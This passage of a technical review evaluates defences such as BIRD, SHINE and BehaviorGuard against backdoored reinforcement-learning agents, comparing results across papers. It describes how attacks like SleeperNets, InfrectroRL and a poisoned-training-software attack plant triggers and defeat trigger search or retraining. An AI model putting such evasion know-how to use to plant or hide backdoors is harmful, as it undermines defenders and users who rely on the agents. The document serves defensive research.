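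Retraining is done once, whereas a guard adds computation to every step. The slowdown can be small. With BehaviorGuard running, 1,000 Atari games took 16.2 minutes instead of 13.8. Plan2Cleanse adds little computation until a known trigger appears, but it then needs a simulator that can start from the agent's current situation, which is much harder to provide on a real road than in a game.

An alarm is useful only if the agent can then do something safe. A car might slow down and hand over to the driver, but a humanoid robot in mid-stride has no obvious safe action. The backdoor also still works for anyone who copies the policy without its guard. A defender with access to the weights could use a guard first and save the frames it flags. If the alarms are right, those frames contain the true trigger, which BIRD's retraining lacks.

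## Does removal still work when the trigger changes?

BIRD works well when the trigger is a small patch of a different shape or size. It recovers less performance when the attacker limits the false rewards or spreads the trigger over several time steps. It failed in tests on backdoors that an attacker had inserted directly into trained policies.

### Patches of other shapes and sizes

Chen and colleagues varied the trigger in Space Invaders, using TrojDRL's untargeted attack. Instead of their usual 3×3 square, they tried a circle, a triangle and two larger squares. They also raised the *poisoning rate*, the share of training frames that carry the trigger. For each variation, they trained five new backdoored policies and tested them alongside the five clean policies from their main detection experiment.

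| Variation | F1 | Backdoors caught | False alarms | Score after repair, no trigger | Score after repair, true trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 square, rate 0.1 (default) | 1.000 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 529 | 543 |
| Circle | 0.909 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 536 | 501 |
| Triangle | 1.000 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 609 | 575 |
| 5×5 square | 0.833 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 601 | 557 |
| 7×7 square | 0.889 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 636 | 629 |
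| Poisoning rate 0.2 | 1.000 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 540 | 544 |
| Poisoning rate 0.4 | 0.889 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 471 | 428 |

The paper reports only F1 scores, but each test used five backdoored and five clean policies, so each score fits only one combination of hits and false alarms. The lowest score, 0.833 for the 5×5 square, means that BIRD caught all five backdoored policies but also flagged two clean ones. Clean policies have no trigger, so the trigger's size can't have caused those false alarms. BIRD had flagged none of the same five clean policies in the default test, so its result for a clean policy seems to vary from run to run. With the new triggers, BIRD missed only two of 30 backdoored policies.

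The repair also worked across these variations. The lowest score after it with the true trigger present was 428, at the highest poisoning rate. Those agents also had the lowest score without the trigger, so heavy poisoning may have made them weaker players even before the repair. Chen and colleagues don't give the scores before repair for each variation. In the default setup, those scores were 610 without the trigger and 19 with it, so the mitigation rate there is 0.89.

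All of these triggers are fixed, dense patches in one game, and none looks like part of the scenery. If the agent sees 84×84 pixels, as Atari agents usually do, even the 7×7 square covers only 0.7% of the screen. Enlarging a solid square in the corner from 3×3 to 7×7 raises BIRD's size penalty from 9 to 49, but raises its penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels only from 6 to 14. A trigger made of scattered pixels would be a much harder test of the second penalty.

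The paper also tests only increases in the poisoning rate, which should make the search easier than decreases would, because more false rewards distort the value network more. It gives the rates without a unit, but 0.1 is well above the 0.025% that was enough for Kiourti and colleagues, whether it means 10% or 0.1%.

Yu and colleagues provide some evidence on TrojDRL's targeted attack, which may raise the value network's predictions much less than the untargeted attack does. Their main comparison seems to use a targeted attack, because the scores before repair match those they report for a targeted version. In that comparison, BIRD recovered 90% of the lost score in Breakout, 89% in Space Invaders and 98% in Seaquest, so it seems to work against the targeted attack too.

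### Two attacks designed to defeat BIRD

BIRD computes a separate pattern for each frame, so in principle it can follow a moving trigger. To test this, Chen and colleagues trained Space Invaders agents on a trigger that changed shape and position from state to state. The agents hardly learned to react to it. Their average score under the trigger fell only from 580 to 510 in the untargeted version and to 445 in the targeted one.

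These are losses of 12% and 23%, so there was little damage to repair. A reward test with a threshold of −0.9 would also pass such agents, even if the search found the trigger exactly. The claim that BIRD is robust to freely moving triggers therefore rests on its design, because there was no successful attack to test it on. Yuan and Guo also struggled to plant a moving trigger in Pong, so attackers may too.

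The other attack was designed to defeat the neuron reset. Chen and colleagues trained backdoored policies with a penalty on large weights, which should stop any neuron from becoming extremely active. BIRD still raised the average score under the trigger from 170 to 512, while the score without the trigger fell from 582 to 563. The mitigation rate was 0.83, slightly below the 0.89 for the default attack.

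This is a success, but the attack may not have been a hard test of the reset. BIRD selects the 10 to 30 neurons that are most active relative to the others, so a penalty that makes every neuron less active doesn't necessarily change the selection. To defeat BIRD, an attacker would have to move the backdoor into neurons outside that group, and Chen and colleagues don't report whether the penalty did so. The penalty did weaken the backdoor, since agents without the penalty scored only 19 under the trigger. That fits the experiments of Ma, Lin and colleagues, in which weight decay, a very similar technique, mostly made attacks less effective.

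Chen and colleagues report only repair results for this attack, but detection could be the bigger problem. The true trigger cut these agents' scores by 71%, which is too little to reach the detection threshold of −0.9. Unless the restored trigger lowered scores more than the true one did, a defender would pass these policies as clean and never repair them.

### Smaller rewards and longer triggers

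Yu and colleagues tested BIRD and SHINE on three newer types of attack. In the first, the attacker keeps the false rewards within set limits. The second uses a sequential trigger in single-agent games. A patch appears in each corner of the screen in turn over four time steps, and the agent then takes the poisoned actions. The third targets teams, using a sequential trigger made of moves by several agents, similar to the one in *BLAST*.

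The table gives mitigation rates. Yu and colleagues report a single average for standard attacks, 0.883 for BIRD. The first three rows break that average down by type of game, using their published scores.

| Attack | BIRD | SHINE | BehaviorGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, single-agent games | 0.92 | 1.25 | 1.09 |
| Standard, two-player games | 0.79 | 0.99 | 1.06 |
| Standard, teams | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
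| Limited false rewards | 0.641 | 0.722 | 1.090 |
| Sequential trigger, single-agent games | 0.737 | 0.875 | 0.981 |
| Sequential trigger, teams | 0.817 | 0.840 | 0.953 |

The overall average understates how much BIRD's rate falls. For sequential triggers, the rate drops from 0.92 to 0.74 in single-agent games and from 0.96 to 0.82 in teams. The averages for single-agent games cover slightly different sets of games for each method. The result for teams is the least certain, because its standard deviation is 0.12, almost as large as the drop.

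Yu and colleagues developed BehaviorGuard, so they had an interest in showing that it beats the older methods. Some of them also helped develop earlier attacks that the two sequential attacks are modelled on. Still, the falls are in the direction that BIRD's assumptions would predict.

Smaller false rewards give BIRD's search less to find. Rathbun, Oprea and Amato (2024) point out in *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* that training programs often clip rewards to a fixed range, which removes very large false rewards. With rewards limited to the game's normal range, TrojDRL succeeded on only 22.5% of triggered frames in Qbert, while their own attack, Q-Incept, succeeded on 100%. Q-Incept alters the training records so that the poisoned action seems to have led to good results.

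Their proof shows how weak the signal for BIRD can become. Ignoring the cap on rewards, the value of the poisoned action $a^+$ on a frame with the trigger, $\tilde{s}$, is

$$Q(\tilde{s}, a^+) = Q(s, a^*) + \frac{\hat{r} - L}{\gamma},$$

where $a^*$ is the best action on the same frame without the trigger, $\hat{r}$ is the reward from the previous step, and $L$ is the lowest reward the game gives. In Breakout, most steps earn nothing and $L$ is 0, so the last term is usually zero. The trigger then adds nothing to the value of playing well, and BIRD's search has no reason to prefer it. The version that Rathbun and colleagues tested uses somewhat stronger false rewards, which may be why BIRD still recovered 64% of the lost performance.

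A weak signal can't fully explain the drops, though, because SHINE doesn't search with the value network and its rate also fell, from 1.25 to 0.72. These backdoors may also be harder to unlearn. Yu and colleagues attribute the drops to poor identification of the trigger, but they don't report how closely the restored triggers matched the true ones.

**Sequential triggers in single-agent games.** BIRD assumes that the poisoned action comes at the same moment as the trigger, but in a sequential trigger, a patch in one corner does nothing by itself. If the attacker always completed the sequence during training, the value network would learn to predict the false reward as soon as the first patch appeared. BIRD's search could then settle on that first patch, which raises the network's predictions without activating the backdoor. The agent would play normally when shown that patch, so retraining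 would have nothing to correct.

BIRD may have done as well as it did because the trigger was short. Atari agents usually see the last four frames at once, so a four-step trigger fits into one observation and BIRD can in principle reconstruct all of it, but a 40-step trigger wouldn't fit.

In team games, a sequential trigger depends on what several agents do and in what order. BIRD restores a trigger that covers only a single moment, so it can probably capture only part of the sequence. The neuron reset may make up for some of this, since it needs only a pattern that activates the same shortcut as the full trigger.

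### A false reward that lowers the prediction

Rathbun and colleagues also developed SleeperNets, which should be even harder for BIRD in theory. When its rewards aren't limited, SleeperNets adjusts them so that a frame with the trigger is worth 1 if the agent takes the poisoned action and 0 otherwise, whatever happens afterwards. An ordinary Breakout frame was worth about 5 in the earlier illustration, so the trigger would lower the value network's prediction, and a search for the highest prediction would move away from the trigger.

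Chen, Chin and colleagues tested BIRD on patch backdoors planted with this method. In Pong, BIRD raised the average score under the trigger from 0.033 to 0.960, compared with 1.000 without the trigger, for a mitigation rate of 0.96. In Breakout, it raised the average score under the trigger from 16.25 to 19.90, compared with 22.93 without the trigger, for a mitigation rate of 0.55.

The difference between the games fits the theory. Chen, Chin and colleagues ended each game of Pong at the first point. If the agents also trained that way, no ordinary frame could be worth more than 1, so the trigger would look at least as good as anything else on the screen. But two games are too few to confirm the theory, and the Breakout trigger did little damage to begin with. In both games, BIRD's reported scores are identical with and without the trigger, down to the standard deviations. This could mean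 that the repaired agents ignored the patch completely or that someone copied a row by mistake.

### Backdoors written into a finished policy

An attacker can backdoor a policy without using false rewards by changing its weights after training. In *Beyond Training-time Poisoning*, Vyas, Caron and colleagues (2025) built such an attack, InfrectroRL, for an attacker who intercepts a public model and uploads an altered copy. They then tested two defences, BIRD and SHINE, on policies backdoored by InfrectroRL and by TrojDRL. The table gives average scores after each defence, with the trigger present.

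| Defence and attack | Pong | Breakout | Space Invaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIRD, TrojDRL | 20.0 | 275.0 | 548.0 |
| BIRD, InfrectroRL | −19.9 | 16.9 | 263.5 |
| SHINE, TrojDRL | 20.9 | 330.0 | 545.0 |
| SHINE, InfrectroRL | −20.4 | 5.0 | 190.0 |

The TrojDRL results show that both defences were working properly. Against InfrectroRL, both failed almost completely in Breakout and in Pong, where the worst possible score is −21. In Space Invaders, scores after BIRD ranged from 115 to 620. At least one game matched a normal agent's score of about 600, but the average was less than half that.

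BIRD fails here because it relies on the value network to find the trigger, and that network never learned from a false reward. The search therefore has nothing to lead it to the trigger, as also happens when a seller supplies a harmless value network. BIRD then probably resets the wrong neurons, and the agent never trains against anything like the true trigger.

SHINE's failure is more surprising. The method looks for the trigger in lost games and retrains the agent where the true trigger keeps appearing, so it shouldn't matter how the backdoor got into the weights. SHINE may have failed because the altered agents took the attacker's action on at least 99% of triggered frames, which left PPO few other actions to learn from. But TrojDRL's Pong agents took the attacker's action almost as consistently, and SHINE repaired them. The paper's main text doesn't report how well SHINE restored the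 trigger, which would help to show where it went wrong.

Vyas, Caron and colleagues also describe TrojanentRL, which hides the attack in a piece of training software. They argue that it defeats every defence based on retraining, because retraining with the same software plants the backdoor again. They don't test this against BIRD or SHINE. The argument also holds only if the defender uses the compromised software, so defenders should retrain with a copy from a source the supplier doesn't control.

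### Attacks that still need a test

Rathbun and colleagues tested Bharti and colleagues' filter against Q-Incept in Qbert. With an ordinary trigger, the filter cut the attack's success rate to 18% while the agent still played well. After they adapted the trigger to the filter, no setting both kept the success rate low and let the agent play well. They argue that any defence built around finding or removing a trigger has the same weakness, since the attacker chooses the trigger. That is a reasonable concern about BIRD, but they did not test BIRD, although their conclusion says they demonstrated its shortcomings. Yu and colleagues did test BIRD against Q-Incept and found a partial recovery.

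In *Fox in the Henhouse*, the victim acquires the backdoor by training alongside ready-made agents. Yu and colleagues, who left this attack out of their comparison, note that it changes neither the observations nor the rewards. BIRD might still have a signal to search for if the ready-made agents cause the harmful action to earn reward during training, because the value network would then learn to expect reward after the trigger. If the victim learned the harmful action in some other way, BIRD would not have this signal.

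Two of BIRD's other assumptions hold less well against UNIDOOR, which adjusts the size of the false reward during training and can plant several backdoors in one policy. Ma, Zhou and colleagues found that larger false rewards make a backdoor more reliable but harm normal play. An attacker who wants to stay hidden has a reason to keep them small, which also gives BIRD a weaker signal. A defender could look for several backdoors by repeating BIRD's search with a penalty on patterns that resemble the first result, but BIRD doesn't include this step.

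Ma, Zhou and colleagues tested ordinary fine-tuning and super-fine-tuning against UNIDOOR, but not BIRD or SHINE. Super-fine-tuning changes the learning rate frequently and works well on image classifiers. It lowered the attack success rate faster than ordinary fine-tuning, but the agents' normal performance collapsed and didn't recover. They warn that training is less stable for agents than for classifiers, so a repair that is safe for a classifier may ruin an agent. BIRD's KL limit should help, but only a test would show whether it is enough.

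### Harmful shortcuts that nobody planted

An agent can also learn a harmful shortcut by accident. Suppose a delivery robot trains in warehouses where a green lamp always marks the unloading bay. It may learn to drive towards green lamps, and then fail in a building that uses them for fire exits. All the tests of BIRD and SHINE by Chen and colleagues, Yu and colleagues, Vyas, Caron and colleagues, and Chen, Chin and colleagues used deliberately planted backdoors rather than accidental shortcuts.

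BIRD's search would have to work, and that depends on what the value network learned. The robot's lamp was associated with high rewards during training, so the network should predict a high reward whenever a lamp is in view. Adding a lamp in the wrong place would raise the prediction, draw the robot off course and lower its actual reward, as a planted trigger does. BIRD could plausibly find this shortcut, especially since a lamp is small and solid.

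Searching for conditions that raise the predicted reward would not help find other accidental failures. If glare makes the robot freeze, there is no reason for the value network to predict a high reward from glare. To find the glare, a defender would have to search for conditions that lower the actual reward, as PolicyCleanse and Plan2Cleanse do with an opponent's moves.

BIRD's false alarms may be the closest existing evidence of accidental shortcuts in clean policies. In these cases, the search found a pattern that ruined a clean policy's play. Some of these patterns could be accidental shortcuts, and others could be ordinary adversarial examples. Chen and colleagues counted the false alarms as errors and don't describe what the patterns looked like. In Space Invaders, BIRD flagged certain clean policies in some runs but passed them in others, so if those policies had real shortcuts, it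 didn't find them reliably.

The repair might also need changing. Green lamps, unlike a planted trigger, appear in the clean environment, so BIRD's KL limit on clean frames would preserve the robot's habit of following them there. The neurons that detect lamps may also be useful, for instance for recognising the bay, so resetting them could harm the robot's performance more than resetting neurons that only serve a backdoor.

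## Does removal work across environments, and do independent tests agree?

BIRD repaired agents in all nine setups that Chen and colleagues tested, recovering between 76% and 98% of the performance lost to the trigger. Two other teams have since published Atari results for BIRD. It worked well against TrojDRL in three games, but against a newer attack it recovered only about half of the lost performance in Breakout. A third set of results, from Yu and colleagues, matches the original results too closely to be independent confirmation.

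### BIRD's results in nine setups

For each setup, Chen and colleagues repaired five backdoored policies and averaged their results over 1,000 games. The patch triggers were present at every time step, and the opponent-action triggers came at the start of each game. Atari results are in points, and the rest are win rates.

| Setup | Without trigger, before → after BIRD | With trigger, before → after BIRD | Mitigation rate |
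|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 298 → 320 | 8.0 → 269 | 0.90 |
| Space Invaders | 610 → 529 | 19 → 543 | 0.89 |
| Qbert | 13,488 → 13,389 | 150 → 12,694 | 0.94 |
| Seaquest | 1,719 → 1,741 | 146 → 1,686 | 0.98 |
| StarCraft, QMIX | 74.4% → 70.2% | 6.5% → 70.9% | 0.95 |
| StarCraft, COMA | 93.0% → 89.2% | 1.3% → 90.7% | 0.97 |
| You Shall Not Pass | 52.8% → 48.2% | 16.5% → 46.7% | 0.83 |
| Sumo, humanoids | 28.9% → 27.2% | 11.2% → 25.1% | 0.79 |
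| Run to Goal, ants | 49.7% → 44.2% | 22.5% → 43.1% | 0.76 |

In seven of the nine setups, the agents did slightly worse without the trigger after the repair. The largest relative loss was 13%, in Space Invaders, but scores there varied so much between policies (a standard deviation of more than 90 points) that five policies are too few to establish its size. The QMIX teams lost only 4.2 percentage points, but their results varied much less, so that loss is more likely to be real.

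Extra training alone probably doesn't explain these losses. When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the same policies on clean games, win rates in the three two-player games rose by about one percentage point, whereas BIRD lowered them by 1.7 to 5.5 points. The neuron reset or the practice with the restored trigger probably made the agents play worse.

The mitigation rate doesn't distinguish this loss of skill from a backdoor that still works. The ants have the lowest rate in the table, but after the repair they won 44.2% of games without the trigger and 43.1% with it. The trigger made almost no difference by then, and most of the shortfall came from generally weaker play.

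Breakout shows the opposite pattern. Its rate is higher, but the repaired agents scored 320 without the trigger and 269 with it, so the trigger still lowered their score by 16%. Some of that drop could be unrelated to the backdoor, since a clean Breakout agent in Yuan and Guo's tests lost 29% of its score when the trigger appeared. However, the trigger caused no trouble for Kiourti and colleagues' clean agent. Showing the trigger to clean agents from the same training runs would show how much of the 16% is due to the backdoor.

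### A confirmation that isn't independent

Yu and colleagues' 2026 comparison also gives BIRD's results when the trigger is present. These results can't be compared directly with the 2023 ones because the agents had different scores before the repair. The mitigation rates can be compared, and they are the same in both years' results.

For Breakout, the 2023 rate is $(269 - 8)/(298 - 8) = 0.90$. Yu and colleagues' own agents scored 33.1 with the trigger and 445.3 without it. An agent that recovered 90% of that difference would score

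$$33.1 + 0.90 \times (445.3 - 33.1) = 404.1,$$

and the printed figure is 404.0. The same calculation works in every setup that the two papers share.

| Setup | Mitigation rate in 2023 | Score this rate implies for the 2026 agents | Score printed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 0.900 | 404.1 | 404.0 |
| Space Invaders | 0.887 | 653.3 | 653.2 |
| Seaquest | 0.979 | 1,630.9 | 1,630.8 |
| StarCraft, QMIX | 0.948 | 95.1% | 95.1% |
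| StarCraft, COMA | 0.975 | 93.6% | 93.6% |
| You Shall Not Pass | 0.832 | 43.6% | 43.6% |
| Sumo, humanoids | 0.785 | 29.3% | 29.3% |
| Run to Goal, ants | 0.757 | 42.4% | 42.4% |

The 2026 figures are most likely the 2023 results converted to a new scale, because newly trained agents, repaired by a method that relies on random search, would not reproduce eight recovery rates this exactly. Yu and colleagues don't mention any conversion and describe the figures as averages over 1,000 rounds. Their six figures for Bharti and colleagues' observation filter also match the 2023 results after conversion.

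Converting old results can be a reasonable way to compare papers, but it adds no new evidence about BIRD and weakens two conclusions that the 2026 figures seemed to support.

Chen and colleagues measured BIRD's 90% recovery in Breakout against TrojDRL's untargeted attack. The result therefore doesn't show that BIRD works against the targeted attack, the kind Yu and colleagues use in their main Atari comparison.

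BIRD's average mitigation rate is 0.883 on standard attacks but 0.641 on newer attacks that use limited false rewards. The first figure is the mean of the eight rates published in 2023. The second has no published counterpart, so Yu and colleagues presumably measured it themselves. If so, some of the difference could come from different agents, code or tuning rather than the harder attack. A lower rate on the newer attacks still fits BIRD's assumptions, but the size of the drop is uncertain.

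Yu and colleagues' results for their own agents suggest that such differences can be large. Their untargeted attack lowered the Breakout score by 52%, from 445.3 to 212.5, while the same type of attack lowered the score of Chen and colleagues' agents by 97%. In Seaquest, the losses were 57% for Yu and colleagues' agents and 92% for Chen and colleagues' agents.

### Does ordinary retraining remove the backdoor?

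The two papers' results also seem to conflict on retraining without any special defence. When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned their Breakout agents, the score under the trigger rose only from 8.0 to 10.6. Yu and colleagues report that direct retraining brings the score to 309.0 in Breakout and 752.0 in Space Invaders, where it scores higher than BIRD.

The main difference is whether the trigger appears during retraining. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned in the clean environment, where the trigger never appears. Yu and colleagues say only that they retrained with PPO "under the same environment and training budget". But all eight figures they report for retrained agents under the trigger match converted results from Yuan and Guo, who retrained their agents in an environment where the true trigger kept appearing.

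In Yuan and Guo's Breakout tests, direct retraining raised the score with the trigger from 16.40 to 20.37. The score without the trigger had been 22.33, so the mitigation rate was 0.67, which converts to 309.

The Space Invaders figure seems to contain a mistake. Retraining raised the score of Yuan and Guo's agents from 108 to 639, compared with 685 without the trigger. Their rate of 0.92 would convert to 673, not 752. The printed 752.0 results only if the retrained score of 639 is combined with the pre-repair scores of Chen and colleagues' different agents, 19 and 610. With the right baseline, retraining is only slightly ahead of BIRD, whose rate was 0.89.

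The table compares the original results. Chen and colleagues reported the mitigation rates for fine-tuning without the trigger and for BIRD, and Yuan and Guo reported those for retraining with the true trigger present.

| Setup | Fine-tuning, trigger absent | Retraining, true trigger present | BIRD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 0.01 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| Space Invaders | 0.00 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| StarCraft, QMIX | 0.00 | 0.79 | 0.95 |
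| StarCraft, COMA | 0.04 | 0.78 | 0.97 |
| You Shall Not Pass | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.83 |
| Sumo, humanoids | 0.07 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Run to Goal, ants | −0.04 | 0.60 | 0.76 |

The results no longer contradict each other. An agent that never sees the trigger keeps its backdoor, and one that trains against the true trigger with uncorrupted rewards usually loses much of it. But the middle column comes from different agents, and its Atari backdoors were targeted, so small differences between it and BIRD mean little. The Breakout rate of 0.67 is especially unreliable because the trigger had lowered the score by only six points, and the agent regained four.

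In later studies, clean training also failed to remove backdoors completely. In *Fox in the Henhouse*, further training against normal players reduced the trigger's success rate by only 5%. When opponents showed the trigger 30% of the time, the victim's performance still dropped by 81.4%. Ma, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned agents in two simple control tasks, for one million steps in Acrobot and five million in Pendulum. The backdoor gradually weakened but didn't disappear.

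Retraining an agent directly against the true trigger doesn't always work. In Pong, it left Yuan and Guo's agent with a targeted backdoor at 0.032, but their agent with an untargeted backdoor reached 0.412, not far below SHINE's 0.530. The untargeted agent tries many different moves when it sees the trigger, which gives PPO more to learn from. However, Yuan and Guo don't report that agent's score before retraining, so it may have started with a higher score.

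For a defender, the practical question is whether the trigger has ever shown itself. BIRD is for the harder case, in which it hasn't.

### What two outside teams found

The best independent support for BIRD comes from Vyas, Caron and colleagues, who found that it worked against TrojDRL backdoors, the kind it was designed for. With the trigger present, the repaired agents' average scores in Breakout and Space Invaders were within 3% of those Chen and colleagues reported, and the Pong agents came close to a perfect score. The test covered only three games, all with patch triggers, and BIRD then failed against the team's own new attack.

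Chen, Chin and colleagues give a less favourable picture. Their backdoors came from SleeperNets, which should be harder for BIRD's search.

| Defence | Pong, with trigger | Pong, without | Breakout, with trigger | Breakout, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.033 | 1.000 | 16.25 | 22.93 |
| Neural Cleanse | −0.037 | 0.867 | 6.45 | 8.22 |
| BIRD | 0.960 | 0.960 | 19.90 | 19.90 |
| Observation filter | 0.973 | 0.973 | 21.46 | 21.46 |
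| Plan2Cleanse | 0.950 | 1.000 | 20.50 | 22.93 |

The low scores don't necessarily mean that the agents were weak, because each game of Pong stopped at the first point and each game of Breakout stopped after 550 time steps. The trigger appeared only part of the time, at a rate of 0.25 in Pong and 0.20 in Breakout, whereas Chen and colleagues showed it on every frame. This helps explain why the trigger lowered the Breakout agent's score by only 29%, which leaves little damage for any defence to repair.

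BIRD's mitigation rate in Breakout was 0.55, and the treated agent scored the same with and without the trigger. If those scores are correct, BIRD removed the backdoor, and the whole shortfall in the mitigation rate comes from a loss of general skill. The observation filter's scores also match with and without the trigger, which could happen if the researchers reused the same random seeds.

BIRD may also have had too little training to recover. To keep the comparison fair to their own method, Chen, Chin and colleagues limited BIRD to about 30,000 steps in Pong and 50,000 in Breakout, or roughly 90 full-length Breakout games. When Yu and colleagues timed BIRD, they allowed it 1,000 games of up to 2,000 steps, which could be 40 times as much. An agent needs more training to play normally again after some of its neurons are set to zero, so too little training could easily explain a 13% loss.

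Plan2Cleanse would need more computation in use than this comparison suggests, because it has to plan again whenever it detects the trigger. Each correction in Breakout takes 600 simulated steps. At a trigger rate of 0.20, a 550-step game would contain about 110 triggered frames, so correcting all of them would take about 66,000 simulated steps in a single game, which is more than BIRD's entire budget.

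The observation filter's results in Breakout vary widely between tests. Its mitigation rate was 0.46 in Chen and colleagues' tests and 0.78 in Chen, Chin and colleagues' tests. Yuan and Guo, who used the official code and tried several cut-offs, found that the filtered agent scored 2.5 under the trigger, far below the 16.4 it scored with no defence. A single rerun of BIRD, whether disappointing or impressive, should therefore not count for much.

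### The trouble with reproducing SHINE

Chen, Chin and colleagues also wanted to include SHINE in their comparison, but left it out because they could not reproduce its published performance. They ran the official Atari code, tuned its settings, matched how games ended and how often the trigger appeared, and exchanged several emails with SHINE's first author.

They don't identify the cause, but their setup differed from SHINE's original setup in at least two ways that could matter. SHINE's published Atari results are for TrojDRL, while they tested it on Atari agents with SleeperNets backdoors. They also gave SHINE about as many training steps as their own method, although SHINE is slow and learns from many recorded games.

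Vyas, Caron and colleagues had more success with SHINE, which repaired their TrojDRL agents in all three Atari games. This suggests that SHINE can work when others test it, at least against that attack. Yu and colleagues' high scores for SHINE can't help to show whether it does, because most of them also match the published results after conversion.

The failed attempt doesn't prove the original results wrong. But a user who downloads SHINE's code has less information than Chen, Chin and colleagues had, and may well get a worse result than the paper reports.

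### How long the defences take

Yu and colleagues timed four defences on Atari games, using an RTX 5090 graphics card. The totals were about 1.3 hours for BIRD, 6.8 for SHINE, 2.2 for the observation filter and 0.6 for BehaviorGuard. These totals aren't quite comparable, because only those for the observation filter and BehaviorGuard include the time to play 1,000 games. The table puts all four on the same basis.

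| Defence | Preparation | Playing 1,000 games | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.23 hours | 0.23 hours |
| BIRD | 1.33 hours | 0.23 hours | 1.56 hours |
| SHINE | 6.75 hours | 0.23 hours | 6.98 hours |
| Observation filter | 0.93 hours | 1.29 hours | 2.22 hours |
| BehaviorGuard | 0.31 hours | 0.27 hours | 0.58 hours |

Which defence takes the least computing time depends on how long the agent will be in use. A repaired agent runs at its normal speed, but a guard slows down every game. Repairing the agent with BIRD takes less total time than running the filter after about 380 games, but BehaviorGuard slows each game so little that BIRD needs about 25,000 games to become the faster choice.

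Retraining takes most of BIRD's time, while finding the trigger takes most of SHINE's. Both of SHINE's stages ran about 2.5 times as fast here as in Yuan and Guo's own test, which took 17 hours on an older RTX A6000 card. The newer hardware could explain the difference.

Yuan and Guo defend the 17 hours as within the normal range for training an agent in these benchmark games. But a user with that much computing time could train a new Atari agent instead, which weakens the case for using SHINE on one. Repair makes more sense for agents that took weeks to train, but the timings don't include any. They also leave out the StarCraft and two-player games.

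### Robots and language models

The evidence for BIRD comes only from games and simulated control. Chen and colleagues; Vyas, Caron and colleagues; and Chen, Chin and colleagues tested it on Atari games, StarCraft battles or simulated bodies. Huang and colleagues used a TurtleBot3 to show that a backdoor can work on a physical robot, but not that resetting neurons would remove one.

Among larger models, the closest comparison is Yang and colleagues' repair of models that answer questions about images. Like BIRD, it changes only the part of the network that carries the backdoor, though that part is a pattern across a whole layer rather than a few neurons. The models also give single answers, so the experiment provides little evidence about an agent whose mistakes build up over many steps.

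Using BIRD on a physical robot would probably require a good simulator. Both the detection test and the retraining run the agent with the restored trigger, which could make a real walking robot fall many times.

Language-model agents would need a different search. BIRD's search adjusts pixels by small amounts and is weighted towards smooth patches, but words can't be changed by small amounts, and neighbouring words needn't be similar. The search also requires a value network, which some common ways of training language models with reinforcement learning don't use. Chen, Chin and colleagues add that retraining may be too expensive for very large agents.
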